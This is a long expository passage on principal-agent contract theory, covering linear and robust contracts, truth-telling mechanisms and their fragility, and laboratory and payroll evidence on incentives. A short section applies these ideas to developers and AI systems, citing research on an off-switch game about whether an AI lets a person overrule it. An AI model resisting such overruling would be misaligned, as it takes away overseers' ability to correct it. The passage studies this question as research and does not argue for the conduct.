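Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered a reason in 1987. Georgiadis describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a quarterly quota and checks his sales each morning. Once he has met the quota, he has no reason to go on, and if he is hopelessly behind, he gives up too. He may also push sales into the next quarter to get a head start. A commission avoids these problems because each sale earns him the same amount, however many he has already made.

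In the simplest version of their model, the agent sells one unit or none in each period, and sees his past sales before choosing how hard to work next. The best contract pays a base wage plus the same bonus for every sale. In the continuous version, his effort sets the average rate at which a randomly moving total changes, and under the best contract his pay is a linear function of the final total.

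That final total follows a normal distribution, as in Mirrlees's example, but the best contract is now pay that is linear in output instead of a severe penalty that is rarely imposed. The contract changes because the agent can now watch output and adjust his effort. Under Mirrlees's penalty, he could coast until output drifted near the cut-off and only then start working. Surprisingly, giving the agent more freedom has made the best contract simpler.

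The best share of output for the agent is

1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures his dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ is the rate at which extra effort gets harder. If rσ²c″ equals 1 he gets half. If the variance then doubles, he gets a third. A principal who misjudges the noise a little will get the share a little wrong, whereas Mirrlees's principal could be ruinously wrong.

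The linear result still requires that the agent's attitude to risk not change as he earns more, and that his situation look the same at every moment, whatever has happened so far. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, argues that the result comes more from this sameness than from the agent's freedom. The Royal Swedish Academy adds that the model doesn't explain why so many contracts include a floor on pay. Georgiadis lists similar models in which other contracts are best. If the agent controls both the average and the spread of output, a single bonus can be best, and another way of modelling his freedom leads to something like a stock option.

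Holmström and Milgrom suspected that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, and that no "traditional Bayesian model" could show this. In such a model, the principal assigns a probability to everything she is unsure of. Carroll followed up on their suggestion with a model that leaves those probabilities out.

### A guarantee without a full list of actions

In Carroll's model, both sides are risk-neutral and pay cannot fall below zero. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but there may be others, and she has no idea which or how likely they are. She therefore judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it. It is natural to assume unknown actions when nobody could list everything the agent might do. Dütting and colleagues mention that AI agents may have huge sets of possible actions.

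Suppose she gives the agent a share a of output, and knows that he could take an action with average output y at cost c. That action would leave him ay − c. If he chooses something else, with average output Y and cost C, it must be at least as good for him:

aY − C ≥ ay − c.

No action costs him less than nothing, so aY ≥ ay − c, which means Y ≥ y − c/a. The principal keeps the fraction 1 − a of this output, so her expected gain is at least

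(1 − a)(y − c/a).

Giving the agent a larger share a raises the output the principal can count on but lowers the fraction she keeps. Her guaranteed payoff is the product of the two, y + c − ay − c/a. This is largest when c/a² = y, so the best share is a = √(c/y), which guarantees her (√y − √c)².

In the website example, high effort produces 80 on average and costs the designer 10. An owner who knows only this about his options should give him about 35 per cent of what he produces, which guarantees her about 33 on average. In the worst case, he has a shortcut that costs him nothing and produces about 52 on average. He is then as well off taking the shortcut as working hard, and if he takes it, she gets only the guaranteed amount.

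The original bonus of 25 on a success worth 100 was a 25 per cent share. It gave the owner 60 when her model was right, and it guarantees her 30. Raising the share to 35 per cent lowers her gain in the original model to about 52, but it slightly improves her guarantee and leaves considerable room for error about the designer's cost of effort. The designer whose effort cost 10.1, and who slacked under the old bonus, would work hard under the new one.

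A linear contract can give the owner a better guarantee than a bonus. Suppose the site could earn any amount up to 100, and the owner pays the designer 25 if it earns at least 50. Hard work still leaves him 10, but so does a free shortcut that earns exactly 50 four times in ten and nothing otherwise. If the shortcut succeeds slightly more often, he will prefer it, and the owner will get only about 10. The bonus is weakest at earnings of 50, where each of them gets 25. If she instead pays him half of all earnings, he never gets less than under the bonus, and hard work leaves him 0.5 × 80 − 10 = 30. He will switch to a shortcut only if it leaves him at least that much, and she always gets as much as she pays him, so she can count on at least 30 too. Carroll proves that a linear contract can match or beat the guarantee of any other contract.

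The result still holds if the agent has an outside option that the contract must match, if the principal knows that high output takes effort, or even if she fears only one unknown action, provided that this action could be anything. It fails if she knows that the unknown actions are close to the known ones. It also fails without limited liability, because she can then guarantee herself 70 by selling the project. Finally, it fails if she can pick at random between linear contracts, which Kambhampati (2022) showed in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* can guarantee her strictly more than any single contract does.

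The best share is more sensitive to assumptions than the contract's linear form is. Suppose the owner learns that the designer could also produce 40 on average at no cost, as he can in the original example. A tiny share now guarantees her almost 40, which is more than 33, so the best share falls from 35 per cent to nearly zero. Carroll also warns economists not to cite the theorem when they assume a linear contract and then choose the share as if they knew everything, a method that gives 25 per cent in the website example.

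### Unforeseen actions and unforeseen losses

The bound still holds only if a court can measure output and enforce the share. The agent must also pursue his own payoff, though small lapses do limited harm. If the designer's choice leaves him worse off than his best option would, the owner's guarantee of 33 falls by at most 1.8 times his loss. Large private benefits are a more serious problem. Carroll says the model does not suit an agent who might steal all the output, since no share of the proceeds would give him more than the theft.

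Output must also have a known minimum, which was zero in the derivation. Suppose the designer finds a free shortcut that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaks the customers' data, costing the owner 2,000. At a 35 per cent share, he expects about 32 from the shortcut and 18 from careful work, because he shares in the successes and pays nothing towards the leak. She expects to lose about 142 if he takes the shortcut. The contract was supposed to protect her against actions she hadn't thought of, but it does so only if output can't fall below zero.

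If she knows the worst possible loss, L, Carroll's method still applies with output measured from −L instead of from zero. The best contract then gives the designer a share of everything above the worst case, so she pays him even when the site earns nothing. Her guarantee becomes

(√(80 + L) − √10)² − L,

which is positive only if L is below 122.5. Beyond that, no single contract guarantees her a profit, and if she cannot put any limit on the loss, she has no guarantee at all.

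## Complete information and what happens when it is nearly true

Carroll's principal has to settle for a guarantee because she doesn't know everything the agent could do. The standard model assumes complete information, so its principal does know. Economists distinguish complete information from perfect information and symmetric information.

Information is complete when the rules, each side's options and everyone's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Information is perfect when each player has seen every earlier move before making a decision. It is symmetric when nobody knows anything relevant that the others don't. Chess has all three properties. Two people betting on a coin that has already landed under a cup have symmetric but not perfect information, since neither has seen how it fell.

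The web designer and the owner have complete information even though she can't see his effort, because his costs, options and preferences are common knowledge. In Rasmusen's classification, information in models like this starts out symmetric and becomes asymmetric once the agent has acted in private, but it stays complete. If only the designer knew how skilled he was, information would be incomplete.

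Theorists usually handle incomplete information with a device that John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. They imagine that Nature deals each player a set of payoffs at the start, like a hand of cards. Players can't see each other's payoffs, but the probabilities are common knowledge, so the device weakens the assumption of complete information without removing it.

Information is never exactly complete in practice, so a user of these theorems needs to know what happens when it is nearly complete. In the website example, a slightly larger bonus would have protected the owner against a small error about the cost of effort. A famous result about contracts from the 1980s depends much more heavily on complete information, and no similar safety margin makes it hold when information is only nearly complete.

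### A contract that gets people to tell the truth

A court can't tell a good haircut from a bad one, but Rasmusen's client and her barber can. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed how a contract can use this shared knowledge. A court can check what the two announced, so the contract can set the price according to their announcements, provided it gives them a reason to be truthful. Moore and Repullo proved that such contracts, with at most three stages, can carry out almost any rule for matching outcomes to circumstances, usually as long as there is a private good, such as money, to transfer.

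*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains the method with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has a good that cost him nothing to make. It is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. They want to trade in either case, at a price equal to what the good is worth. Both can see the quality but a court cannot, so they sign the following contract.

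1. The buyer announces the quality. If she says "high", she pays 14 and the matter ends.
2. If she says "low", the seller can accept this, and she pays 10.
3. If he challenges her instead, she pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If she buys it, the seller receives the 6 and the fine as well. If she refuses, he also has to pay a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

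| Quality | Buyer says | What follows | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Trade at 14 | 0 | 14 |
| High | Low | Seller accepts | 4 | 10 |
| High | Low | Seller challenges, buyer buys | −1 | 15 |
| High | Low | Seller challenges, buyer refuses | −2 | −2 |
| Low | High | Trade at 14 | −4 | 14 |
| Low | Low | Seller accepts | 0 | 10 |
| Low | Low | Seller challenges, buyer buys | −5 | 15 |
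| Low | Low | Seller challenges, buyer refuses | −4 | −4 |

The buyer tells the truth because of what would happen at the last decision. By then she has lost the fine whatever she does, so she compares buying at 6 with an even chance of getting the good for free. If the good is worth 14, buying leaves her 8 and refusing leaves her 7, so she buys. If it is worth 10, buying leaves her 4 and refusing leaves her 5, so she refuses. Her choice at a price of 6 therefore shows whether she lied.

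The seller can work this out, so he challenges a false "low", which earns him 15 instead of 10, but not a true one, because that would cost him 4. The buyer can predict this, so when the good is worth 14 she says so and breaks even, because lying would leave her with −1. These strategies form the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine in it. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best for them at every point in the game, including points they never reach.

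If people could rely on such contracts, it would hardly matter that courts can't verify quality. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used this reasoning to question a leading theory that firms own assets because ownership protects people where contracts can't.

### When both sides are almost certain

Now suppose that the good is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Neither side observes the quality directly, but each gets a private signal of it. The seller's signal is wrong about once in a hundred times and the buyer's about once in ten thousand. Each side is therefore nearly certain of the quality, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on.

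Suppose the buyer always reports her signal honestly, and a seller who got a high signal hears her say "low". Since he takes her to be honest, one of the two signals must be wrong, and the odds are 200 to 1 that it is his and the quality is low. A challenge would almost certainly lose him 4 instead of earning him 10, so he accepts her report. But then a buyer with a high signal can say "low" and pay 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14. She has no reason to be honest, which contradicts the starting assumption.

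More accurate signals make this worse. If the seller erred once in a thousand times and the buyer once in a million, the odds would be 2,000 to 1, and the seller would be even more willing to believe her over his own signal. He knows that her "low" is a lie only when the doubt is exactly zero. Larger fines don't help either, because they make a mistaken challenge more expensive. Aghion and colleagues also rule out any equilibrium in which the buyer is almost always honest and the seller almost always challenges a "low" that contradicts his signal.

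A different pattern of errors can lead to an equilibrium in which the buyer says "low" whatever her signal and the seller never challenges her. Suppose that when the two signals disagree, the low one is usually right. If the seller challenged her, the buyer could take this to mean that he had seen a low signal, conclude that the good was probably poor, and refuse to buy it at 6. The seller would then lose money, so he doesn't challenge her, and the price is 10 even when the good is worth 14. This could not happen if the quality were common knowledge, because a challenge could not change her belief about it.

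### Maskin monotonicity

The trouble is not peculiar to this contract. Aghion and colleagues prove a general theorem about multi-stage contracts, using a property that Maskin identified. Let f be the rule that the parties want to carry out, so that f(θ) is the right outcome in circumstances θ, and let u_i(a; θ) be the value of outcome a to person i in those circumstances. Suppose that a is the right outcome in θ′, and that in θ″ nobody has come to prefer any alternative to it:

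if u_i(a; θ′) ≥ u_i(b; θ′), then u_i(a; θ″) ≥ u_i(b; θ″), for every person i and every alternative b.

The rule is Maskin monotonic if a must then be the right outcome in θ″ as well.

A rule that sets the price equal to the good's value isn't monotonic. When the quality is low, the parties should trade at 10. When the quality is high, the buyer likes trade at 10 even better and the seller likes it just as much, so a monotonic rule would keep the price at 10, but the parties want it to rise to 14. Aghion and colleagues note that the rules economists usually study in contract theory aren't monotonic.

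Their theorem covers any contract with finitely many stages and moves that implements a non-monotonic rule through subgame-perfect reasoning when the circumstances are common knowledge. For any such contract, some arbitrarily small departures from common knowledge create an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. That outcome stays wrong in at least one set of circumstances even as the doubts shrink towards zero.

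The proof starts from the strategies that lead to trade at 10 when the quality is low. If the quality is high, nobody can gain by abandoning those strategies alone, because the higher quality does not make anyone newly prefer another outcome to trade at 10. Under common knowledge, subgame perfection still excludes these strategies, because they depend on the buyer's threat to refuse the good at 6, and a buyer who knew that it was worth 14 would accept it. But a buyer with small doubts of the right kind would carry out the threat.

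The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but not how likely people are to end up in it. The theorist also gets to choose the pattern of doubt, whereas a real buyer and seller may have harmless doubts. Experimenters have therefore tested such contracts on people.

### Buyers and sellers in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), tested a version of the contract on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. The good was a container worth either 70 or 20 points to the buyer. The buyer and the seller each privately saw one ball drawn from it. In the rounds without noise, the valuable container held 20 red balls and the other held 20 blue ones. With 5 per cent noise, one ball in each container was the wrong colour, and with 10 per cent noise, two were. Everyone played ten rounds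 without noise and ten with one of the two noise levels, and changed partners every round.

The price was half the value the buyer announced, so an honest buyer of a container worth 70 gained 35. If she announced 20 instead and the seller did not challenge her, she gained 60. If he did challenge her, she paid a fine of 25 and could buy at 25, which left her with 20. The seller could also challenge an honest announcement of 70, and the buyer then lost at least 25.

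Even without noise, buyers of valuable containers lied 30.8 per cent of the time, and still lied about a quarter of the time in the last few rounds. Yet the later stages of the contract worked almost perfectly. Sellers challenged 93 per cent of lies and only 4 per cent of truthful announcements of 70, and buyers who were challenged after lying nearly always bought at 25. At those rates, buyers earned about 10 points more by telling the truth than by lying.

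The buyers didn't believe this. In follow-up sessions with 90 other participants, the experimenters paid buyers to state accurate probabilities. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge about 30 per cent of honest announcements of 70, but sellers challenged only 9 per cent. Buyers expected sellers to challenge 59 per cent of lies, but sellers challenged 85 per cent. A buyer with those average beliefs would expect about 17 points from honesty and 37 from lying. In 73 per cent of the cases where buyers told the truth, their stated beliefs implied that lying would have earned them more, though errors in measuring beliefs may inflate that figure. Much of the honesty in the experiment seems to have come from the buyers' own dislike of lying and not from the contract.

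Buyers who always lied never saw how sellers respond to the truth, so they had no chance to correct their beliefs. In the follow-up sessions, about 27 per cent of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds, and they accounted for nearly two-thirds of all lies.

Buyers who had seen a red ball lied more often when there was noise, 45.9 per cent of the time with 5 per cent noise and 52.2 per cent with 10 per cent noise. In extra sessions with only 1 per cent noise, they lied about as often as with 5 per cent, as the theory might suggest.

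The match with the theory is loose. Sellers still trusted their own signals over buyers' announcements. They challenged more than 85 per cent of low announcements that contradicted what they had seen, so lying was still unprofitable. But the share of buyers who thought that a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42 to 25 per cent. Moreover, if players care only about money, buyers who saw a red ball never lie in the equilibrium that the experimenters consider most plausible. In that equilibrium, the noise does lead sellers to challenge honest buyers, and in the experiment false challenges of low announcements rose from 5 to about 20 per cent. To predict the lies as well, the experimenters had to assume that buyers will pay to punish a seller who challenges them.

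In another variant, sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70. In the second half of those sessions, buyers lied 7 per cent of the time without noise and 27 per cent of the time with 10 per cent noise. This suggests that fear of unfair challenges caused most of the lying when everyone knew the value, and that noise increases lying independently of that fear.

The wish to punish can also make the contract fail when both sides are certain of the value. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke people to retaliate even against legitimate challenges. Estimates from their earlier data suggest that buyers will give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money. The Melbourne experimenters chose their numbers so that revenge cost 60 cents per dollar, to keep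 revenge from affecting the results. In the example with values of 14 and 10, it costs only about 6 cents, because a caught liar who refuses to buy loses 1 and costs the seller 17. On those estimates she would refuse, and sellers would learn not to challenge. Fehr and colleagues added people's taste for reciprocity to the theory and used the revised theory to design a different mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling.

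### Doubts that do less harm

Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, object that the general theorem allows people to be unsure of their own preferences, when they are usually unsure only of other people's. In the paper's example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or refuses. Some workers have an alternative that beats the low wage. If information is complete, the firm offers the high wage only to those workers. That rule isn't Maskin monotonic, since every worker prefers the high wage, yet many firms follow it.

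If workers know their alternatives and the firm is only slightly unsure of them, little changes. The firm offers the low wage when its signal indicates a worker with poor alternatives, and occasionally loses someone. The model fails badly only when the firm knows more about a worker's alternatives than the worker does. The worker may then read a low offer as a sign that he could do better elsewhere and turn it down, so the firm ends up offering everyone the high wage.

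Eccles and Wegner prove that any contract with two stages of alternating moves still works when the players have small doubts, as long as they are certain of their own preferences. Many principal-agent contracts have this form, because the principal makes an offer and the agent responds. But the result covers only the case where the firm is probably exactly right about the worker and occasionally quite wrong. It doesn't cover the website owner who was certain that effort cost 10 when it cost 10.1.

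The Moore-Repullo contract has three stages, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but certainty about one's own preferences helps there too. Suppose the buyer knows the quality for sure and the seller's signal is wrong one time in a hundred. The equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" disappears, because a buyer who knows the good is worth 14 will always take it at 6. Complete honesty remains impossible, for the same reason as before, but there is an equilibrium close to it. In that equilibrium, a seller with a high signal challenges a "low" about four times in five. A buyer whose good is worth 14 then expects 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0 from lying, the same as from honesty, and she lies slightly less than 3 per cent of the time. She lies less often as the seller's errors become rarer. Eccles and Wegner also consider a weaker standard that requires the right outcome only almost always,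 and give an example of a rule that meets it but fails the exact standard.

Other economists have redesigned the contract. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) devised two-stage mechanisms called Simultaneous Report mechanisms. They prove that these can carry out any rule under complete information and can withstand small doubts. In their experiments, one such mechanism led people to tell the truth whether or not there was doubt about the circumstances. It also did better than several earlier designs, and people chose to use it when given the option. Because the 2012 theorem is so general, anyone relying on such a mechanism should check which kinds of doubt its proof allows for. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden show that simple mechanisms can work if people have even a slight preference for telling the truth.

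### Complete information between a developer and an AI system

For a developer and an AI system to have complete information, both would have to know the system's aims, what it can do and how it expects the world to respond to its actions. Each would also have to know that the other knew. The model in *Friend or Foe* drops shared knowledge of the system's aims, and Carroll's drops shared knowledge of all its options. The system's expectations get less attention but matter just as much, because an agent responds to the rewards it expects, not the ones it will actually receive.

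In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) think it very unlikely that a person would understand an AI system's model of the world. They therefore don't assume that the person reasons strategically about the AI agents in their extension of the off-switch game, which is about whether an AI lets a person overrule it. They also point out that two AI agents that both want exactly what the person wants may still come into conflict if they have different beliefs about what that is.

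Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study contracts in which the agent has a false model of the world. The principal knows the true odds of moving from one situation to the next. At each step she offers payments that depend on what happens next, and the agent chooses the action that looks best according to its own odds. The contract must therefore be incentive-compatible under the agent's beliefs, while the amount the principal pays depends on the true odds.

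The best contracts were computed for small random problems with five situations, three actions and three steps, and the results were averaged over 20 trials. When the agent's model was wrong, the principal promised larger payments than when both sides had the same model, but she paid out less. The agent overestimated what it would earn, and the principal did better than with a well-informed agent.

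The website example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a site built with high effort has a 1 in 100 chance of winning an award, that the designer believes the chance is 1 in 5, and that both know a careless site never wins. The owner promises him 50 for an award and nothing otherwise. He expects 0.2 × 50 = 10, which just covers his effort, so he works hard. On average she pays him 0.5 and keeps 79.5, more than the first-best of 70, while he loses 9.5. His average pay has fallen from 20 to 0.5, even though the promised payment has doubled from 25 to 50.

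The owner can do this only if she knows what he believes. If he actually puts the chance of an award at 19 per cent, he expects 9.5 from working hard, so he takes it easy and her gain falls to 40. Yılmaz and colleagues ran simulations in which the principal had to learn the agent's model, and found that even small errors in the estimated odds could greatly reduce her gain. She started with about 300 candidate models and updated her beliefs over 200 episodes. With three steps in each episode, she usually identified the right model if it was on her list. With only one step, the agent rarely or never reached some situations, so several models fitted its behaviour equally well and she could settle on a wrong one. If the true model was not on the list, she was not guaranteed to converge at all, though she lost less when the list contained models close to it.

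These results come from simulations without any theoretical guarantee, and the set-up gives the principal several advantages that a developer may lack. She knows how the world works, whereas in *Friend or Foe* it is the AI that knows the true odds. She also knows what each action costs the agent and sees every action it takes. Seeing the actions is essential for learning what the agent believes. Once she has seen an action, she learns nothing more about those beliefs from its outcome, which depends on the true odds. If the actions were hidden, she would have to infer both the agent's actions and its beliefs from the same outcomes, a problem that Yılmaz and colleagues leave for later work.

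## What experiments and payroll data show about human agents

Yılmaz and colleagues had to simulate their agent, but economists who study human workers have payroll records, field experiments and laboratory games. They have used these to test three kinds of prediction from agency theory. The first is how agents will respond to a contract, and the second is which contracts principals will choose in which circumstances. The third is that a fine, a rule or a promise will matter only through its effect on money and effort, because agents in the theory care about nothing else.

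Prendergast (1999) surveyed the evidence and found that output responds strongly to performance pay. The theory has been less successful at predicting which contracts firms choose.

### Paying by the windscreen and by the tree

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates. They earned about $20 per piece of glass installed, with a guarantee of about $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in a working-paper version of *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 fitters over 19 months. After allowing for the time of year, he put the gain in output per worker at 36 per cent. In the published version, Lazear (2000) put it at 44 per cent. Most of the gap probably arises because the 36 per cent is a difference in logarithms, and a log difference of 0.36 is a rise of about 43 per cent.

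A firm that switches to piece rates can gain because its workers try harder or because its workforce changes. To separate these effects, Lazear compared each fitter with himself before and after the switch. Each installed about 22 per cent more glass (0.20 in logarithms), so roughly half of the total gain came from effort. The rest came from changes in the workforce. Turnover rose, mainly among the slower fitters. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 per cent, nearly all of it because healthier or more motivated fitters replaced those who had taken the most. A given fitter's pay rose by about 10 per cent, so he received about half of what his extra work produced.

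Safelite chose where to introduce piece rates first and had just changed its management, so something other than piece rates may explain its results. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, avoided this problem with an experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. He picked nine planters at random and randomly assigned them to piece rates or fixed wages on three plots of land, for 120 planter-days in all. The planters did not know about the experiment, and the firm told them it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

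The nine tree planters planted 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages, a gain of about 20 per cent. All nine planted more on average when the firm paid them by the tree. The gain was 8 per cent on one plot and 31 per cent on another, and it ranged from under 2 per cent for one planter to about 40 per cent for another, so nobody could have predicted its size without knowing the ground and the planter. The theory correctly predicted the direction of these averages, though in three cases a planter planted fewer trees on piece rates than on fixed wages on the same plot.

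Laboratory participants can also arrive at such contracts through negotiation. In *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2018) had 754 people negotiate contracts in pairs. When the contract could depend on the outcome, most pairs agreed on one that made high effort worth the agent's while, even though the principal could not see the effort. When the contract could not depend on the outcome, most agents whose effort was hidden chose low effort. Letting the pairs talk first led to higher wages and less shirking, which the basic model does not predict because the talk was not binding.

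The half of Safelite's gain that came from a better workforce seems less likely to recur elsewhere than the half that came from effort. In *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack asked casual workers in rural Malawi for the lowest piece rate they would accept, then drew the actual rate at random. They could then measure the effect of the incentive by comparing workers who named the same minimum but drew different rates, and see whom a higher offer would attract by comparing workers who drew the same rate but named different minimums. Higher rates raised output but did not attract more productive workers, and among men they attracted less productive ones. One possible reason is that a slow worker needs more per piece to make the day worthwhile.

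Agents also respond to incentives in ways the principal doesn't want. Georgiadis lists a manufacturer whose higher piece rates raised output but also greatly increased defects, and mortgage officers who approved riskier loans at the end of the month when they were close to a quota. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each surgeon's death rate, doctors stopped performing some procedures on very ill patients. The FBI noticed that its best field offices for intelligence work also wrote the most reports, and in 2007 it started judging offices by the number of pages. A year later, the number of pages was no longer related to quality. These cases are consistent with the prediction that people do more of what earns them a reward.

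### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, the agent's share of output is 1 / (1 + rσ²c″), so the share should fall as the noise σ² rises. This is the theory's best-known prediction about which contracts people write. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected the statistical tests of it.

| Occupation | Studies | Weaker incentives with more risk, as predicted | Stronger incentives with more risk | No clear relation |
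|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchisees | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Sharecroppers, who pay their landlord with part of the crop, keep a larger share where yields or profits are more variable. Firms also franchise more in risky settings, and franchisees, who run an outlet largely for their own profit, have much stronger incentives than managers of company-owned outlets. Lafontaine and Slade (2013) observe that studies of franchising usually find effects with the same sign, so these patterns are well established, but the theory explains them poorly. However, *The Negative Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, a study of the American whaling industry, reports the predicted pattern of weaker incentives where risk is greater.

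Prendergast's explanation starts from a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The Canadian manager gets a salary and a small bonus, while the Armenian manager's pay depends on the project's profit. The formula implies that the Canadian manager should have the stronger incentives, because results are easier to interpret in Canada. But head office knows how to build in Canada, so it gives orders and checks that the manager follows them. In Armenia it doesn't know what to order, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and pays for results.

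In a simple model, a manager knows which of two projects is better and head office does not. The value of each project varies around the same average with standard deviation σ. If head office chooses, it gets the average. A manager with a stake in the result chooses the better project, which is worth σ/√π (about 0.56σ) more on average. If measuring results costs 4 more than checking that the manager is busy, head office should pay a salary when σ is 5, because the manager's knowledge is then worth only 2.8. When σ is 10 the knowledge is worth 5.6, so head office should pay for results. Nobody in the model minds risk, so insurance does not explain why greater uncertainty favours paying for results. Prendergast accepts that risk also makes performance pay more expensive, and argues only that delegation can matter more.

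The argument is plausible, but it can explain a relation of either sign. If managers can falsify the accounts more easily in Armenia, paying for results works less well there and the relation can turn negative again. The argument therefore needs separate evidence, such as a measure of how much authority workers have. *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority* finds that workers have more authority where risk is greater, and that the predicted trade-off appears more strongly once the analysis accounts for authority.

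Another difficulty is that people choose their contracts. Chiappori and Salanié (2002) explain in *Testing Contract Theory* how this can reverse the predicted pattern even if the theory is right. Suppose that c″ is 1 and that a cautious tenant (r = 2) farms a safe crop with a variance of 1, while a bold tenant (r = 0.1) farms a risky crop with a variance of 4. Under the formula, the cautious tenant gets 33 per cent of the crop and the bold one gets 71 per cent. A researcher who sees only the crops and the shares will conclude that risk strengthens incentives. But if the tenants swapped crops, the cautious one's share would fall to 11 per cent and the bold one's would rise to 91 per cent, as the theory predicts. Ackerberg and Botticini, cited by Prendergast, correct for this matching and find that wealthier farmers, who can bear more risk, are more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole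 crop.

Chiappori and Salanié find the same difficulty in insurance. If drivers who buy fuller cover have more accidents, they may have bought it because they knew they were bad drivers, or they may have become careless once they had it. (In most studies of car insurance, including the two economists' own, they don't have more accidents at all. People who buy annuities, though, do live longer than others of the same age and sex.)

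Random assignment solves the problem for questions about behaviour. In the 1970s the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned American families to 14 insurance plans. Outpatient care fell most between the free plan and a plan that charged families a quarter of the bill, and higher charges reduced it little further. But such an experiment can't show whether insurers offer the plans that are optimal in theory, because the experimenter chooses the plans. Predictions about the principal's choice are therefore harder to test than predictions about the agent's response.

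Predictions about which contract a principal will choose may also be less accurate, because a principal can choose the wrong one and hardly notice. In Shearer's experiment, each tree cost the firm about 15 per cent more under fixed wages, but those wages were set at the level the firm usually paid for harder work. He estimates that with a properly chosen fixed wage the difference would be only 2.7 per cent, which a firm could tolerate for years. Lazear reports that Safelite's profits rose after new managers changed its pay system, so even a firm with much more to gain had apparently been using the wrong one.

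### Fines, rules and promises

Lazear wrote in 1996 that his data "unambiguously refuted" the claim that paying for performance can reduce output, but they refute it only for fitters at one company, who were already working for money. The best-known evidence for the claim comes from other settings.

In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. In the basic model a fine can only discourage lateness. A natural reading is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt that they were paying for a service.

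Gneezy and Rustichini also gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received only a flat fee answered about 28 correctly. Those who also got a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23 right, and those who got one or three shekels got about 34 right. A very small payment per correct answer seemed to produce worse results than no such payment.

In a much larger experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, a very small payment increased effort. They paid about 540 people a flat dollar for a repetitive ten-minute task, and paid a similar number the same dollar plus one cent for every thousand points they scored, which came to about two extra cents for a typical participant. The second group averaged 1,883 points and the first 1,521, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The task and participants were different from those in Haifa, so the students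 there may really have done worse for a token payment, but small payments don't reduce effort in general.

In a 2006 laboratory experiment on control, Falk and Kosfeld gave each agent 120 points. The agent could give up any number of them, and the principal received two points for each one given up. The principal could leave the agent free or impose a minimum. A selfish agent gives only what is required, so imposing a minimum should always benefit the principal. But agents left free gave about 23 points on average, while those required to give at least 10 gave only about 17.5. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants, and in 2012 they reported results that largely conflicted with the original. Some agents did appear to resent control, but the effect was mostly small, so it doesn't safely support the advice to avoid controlling people.

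Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007) studied the choice of contract more directly. Principals could use an enforceable contract that fined agents caught shirking, or announce a bonus for good work that they were not obliged to pay. If principals were selfish, they would never pay the bonus, and agents who foresaw this would not work for it. Yet the bonus produced more effort than the fine, and principals came to prefer it. Relying on trust alone, by paying a generous wage in advance and hoping for effort, did worse than the fine. Like the buyers who retaliated against sellers in the truth-telling experiments, many participants would give up money to treat someone as they thought that person deserved.

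Theorists have responded by adding such motives to the model. Georgiadis describes versions in which agents dislike unequal pay or want to return a favour, and a 2003 model by Bénabou and Tirole in which a reward backfires because of what a rational agent infers from it. Suppose the website owner knows whether high effort on this job will cost the designer 6 or 14, and the designer thinks the two equally likely. He expects a cost of 10, so a bonus of 25 should be enough. But an owner who knew the cost was 6 would need to offer only 15. If the designer reasons this way, he infers from the offer of 25 that the cost is 14. He would then need a bonus of 35 to work hard, so he chooses low effort.

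These additions make the model more realistic but its predictions less definite. A reward can now increase or reduce effort, depending on the agent's beliefs and how much he cares about fairness, and the principal seldom knows either.

### Measuring the response instead of assuming it

A principal can find out how agents respond to a contract change by trying it on some of them. Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, show that testing one such change can be enough to predict the response to many others. They adapt the A/B test from marketing, where a firm shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen customers and compares the results, by giving two groups of workers different contracts.

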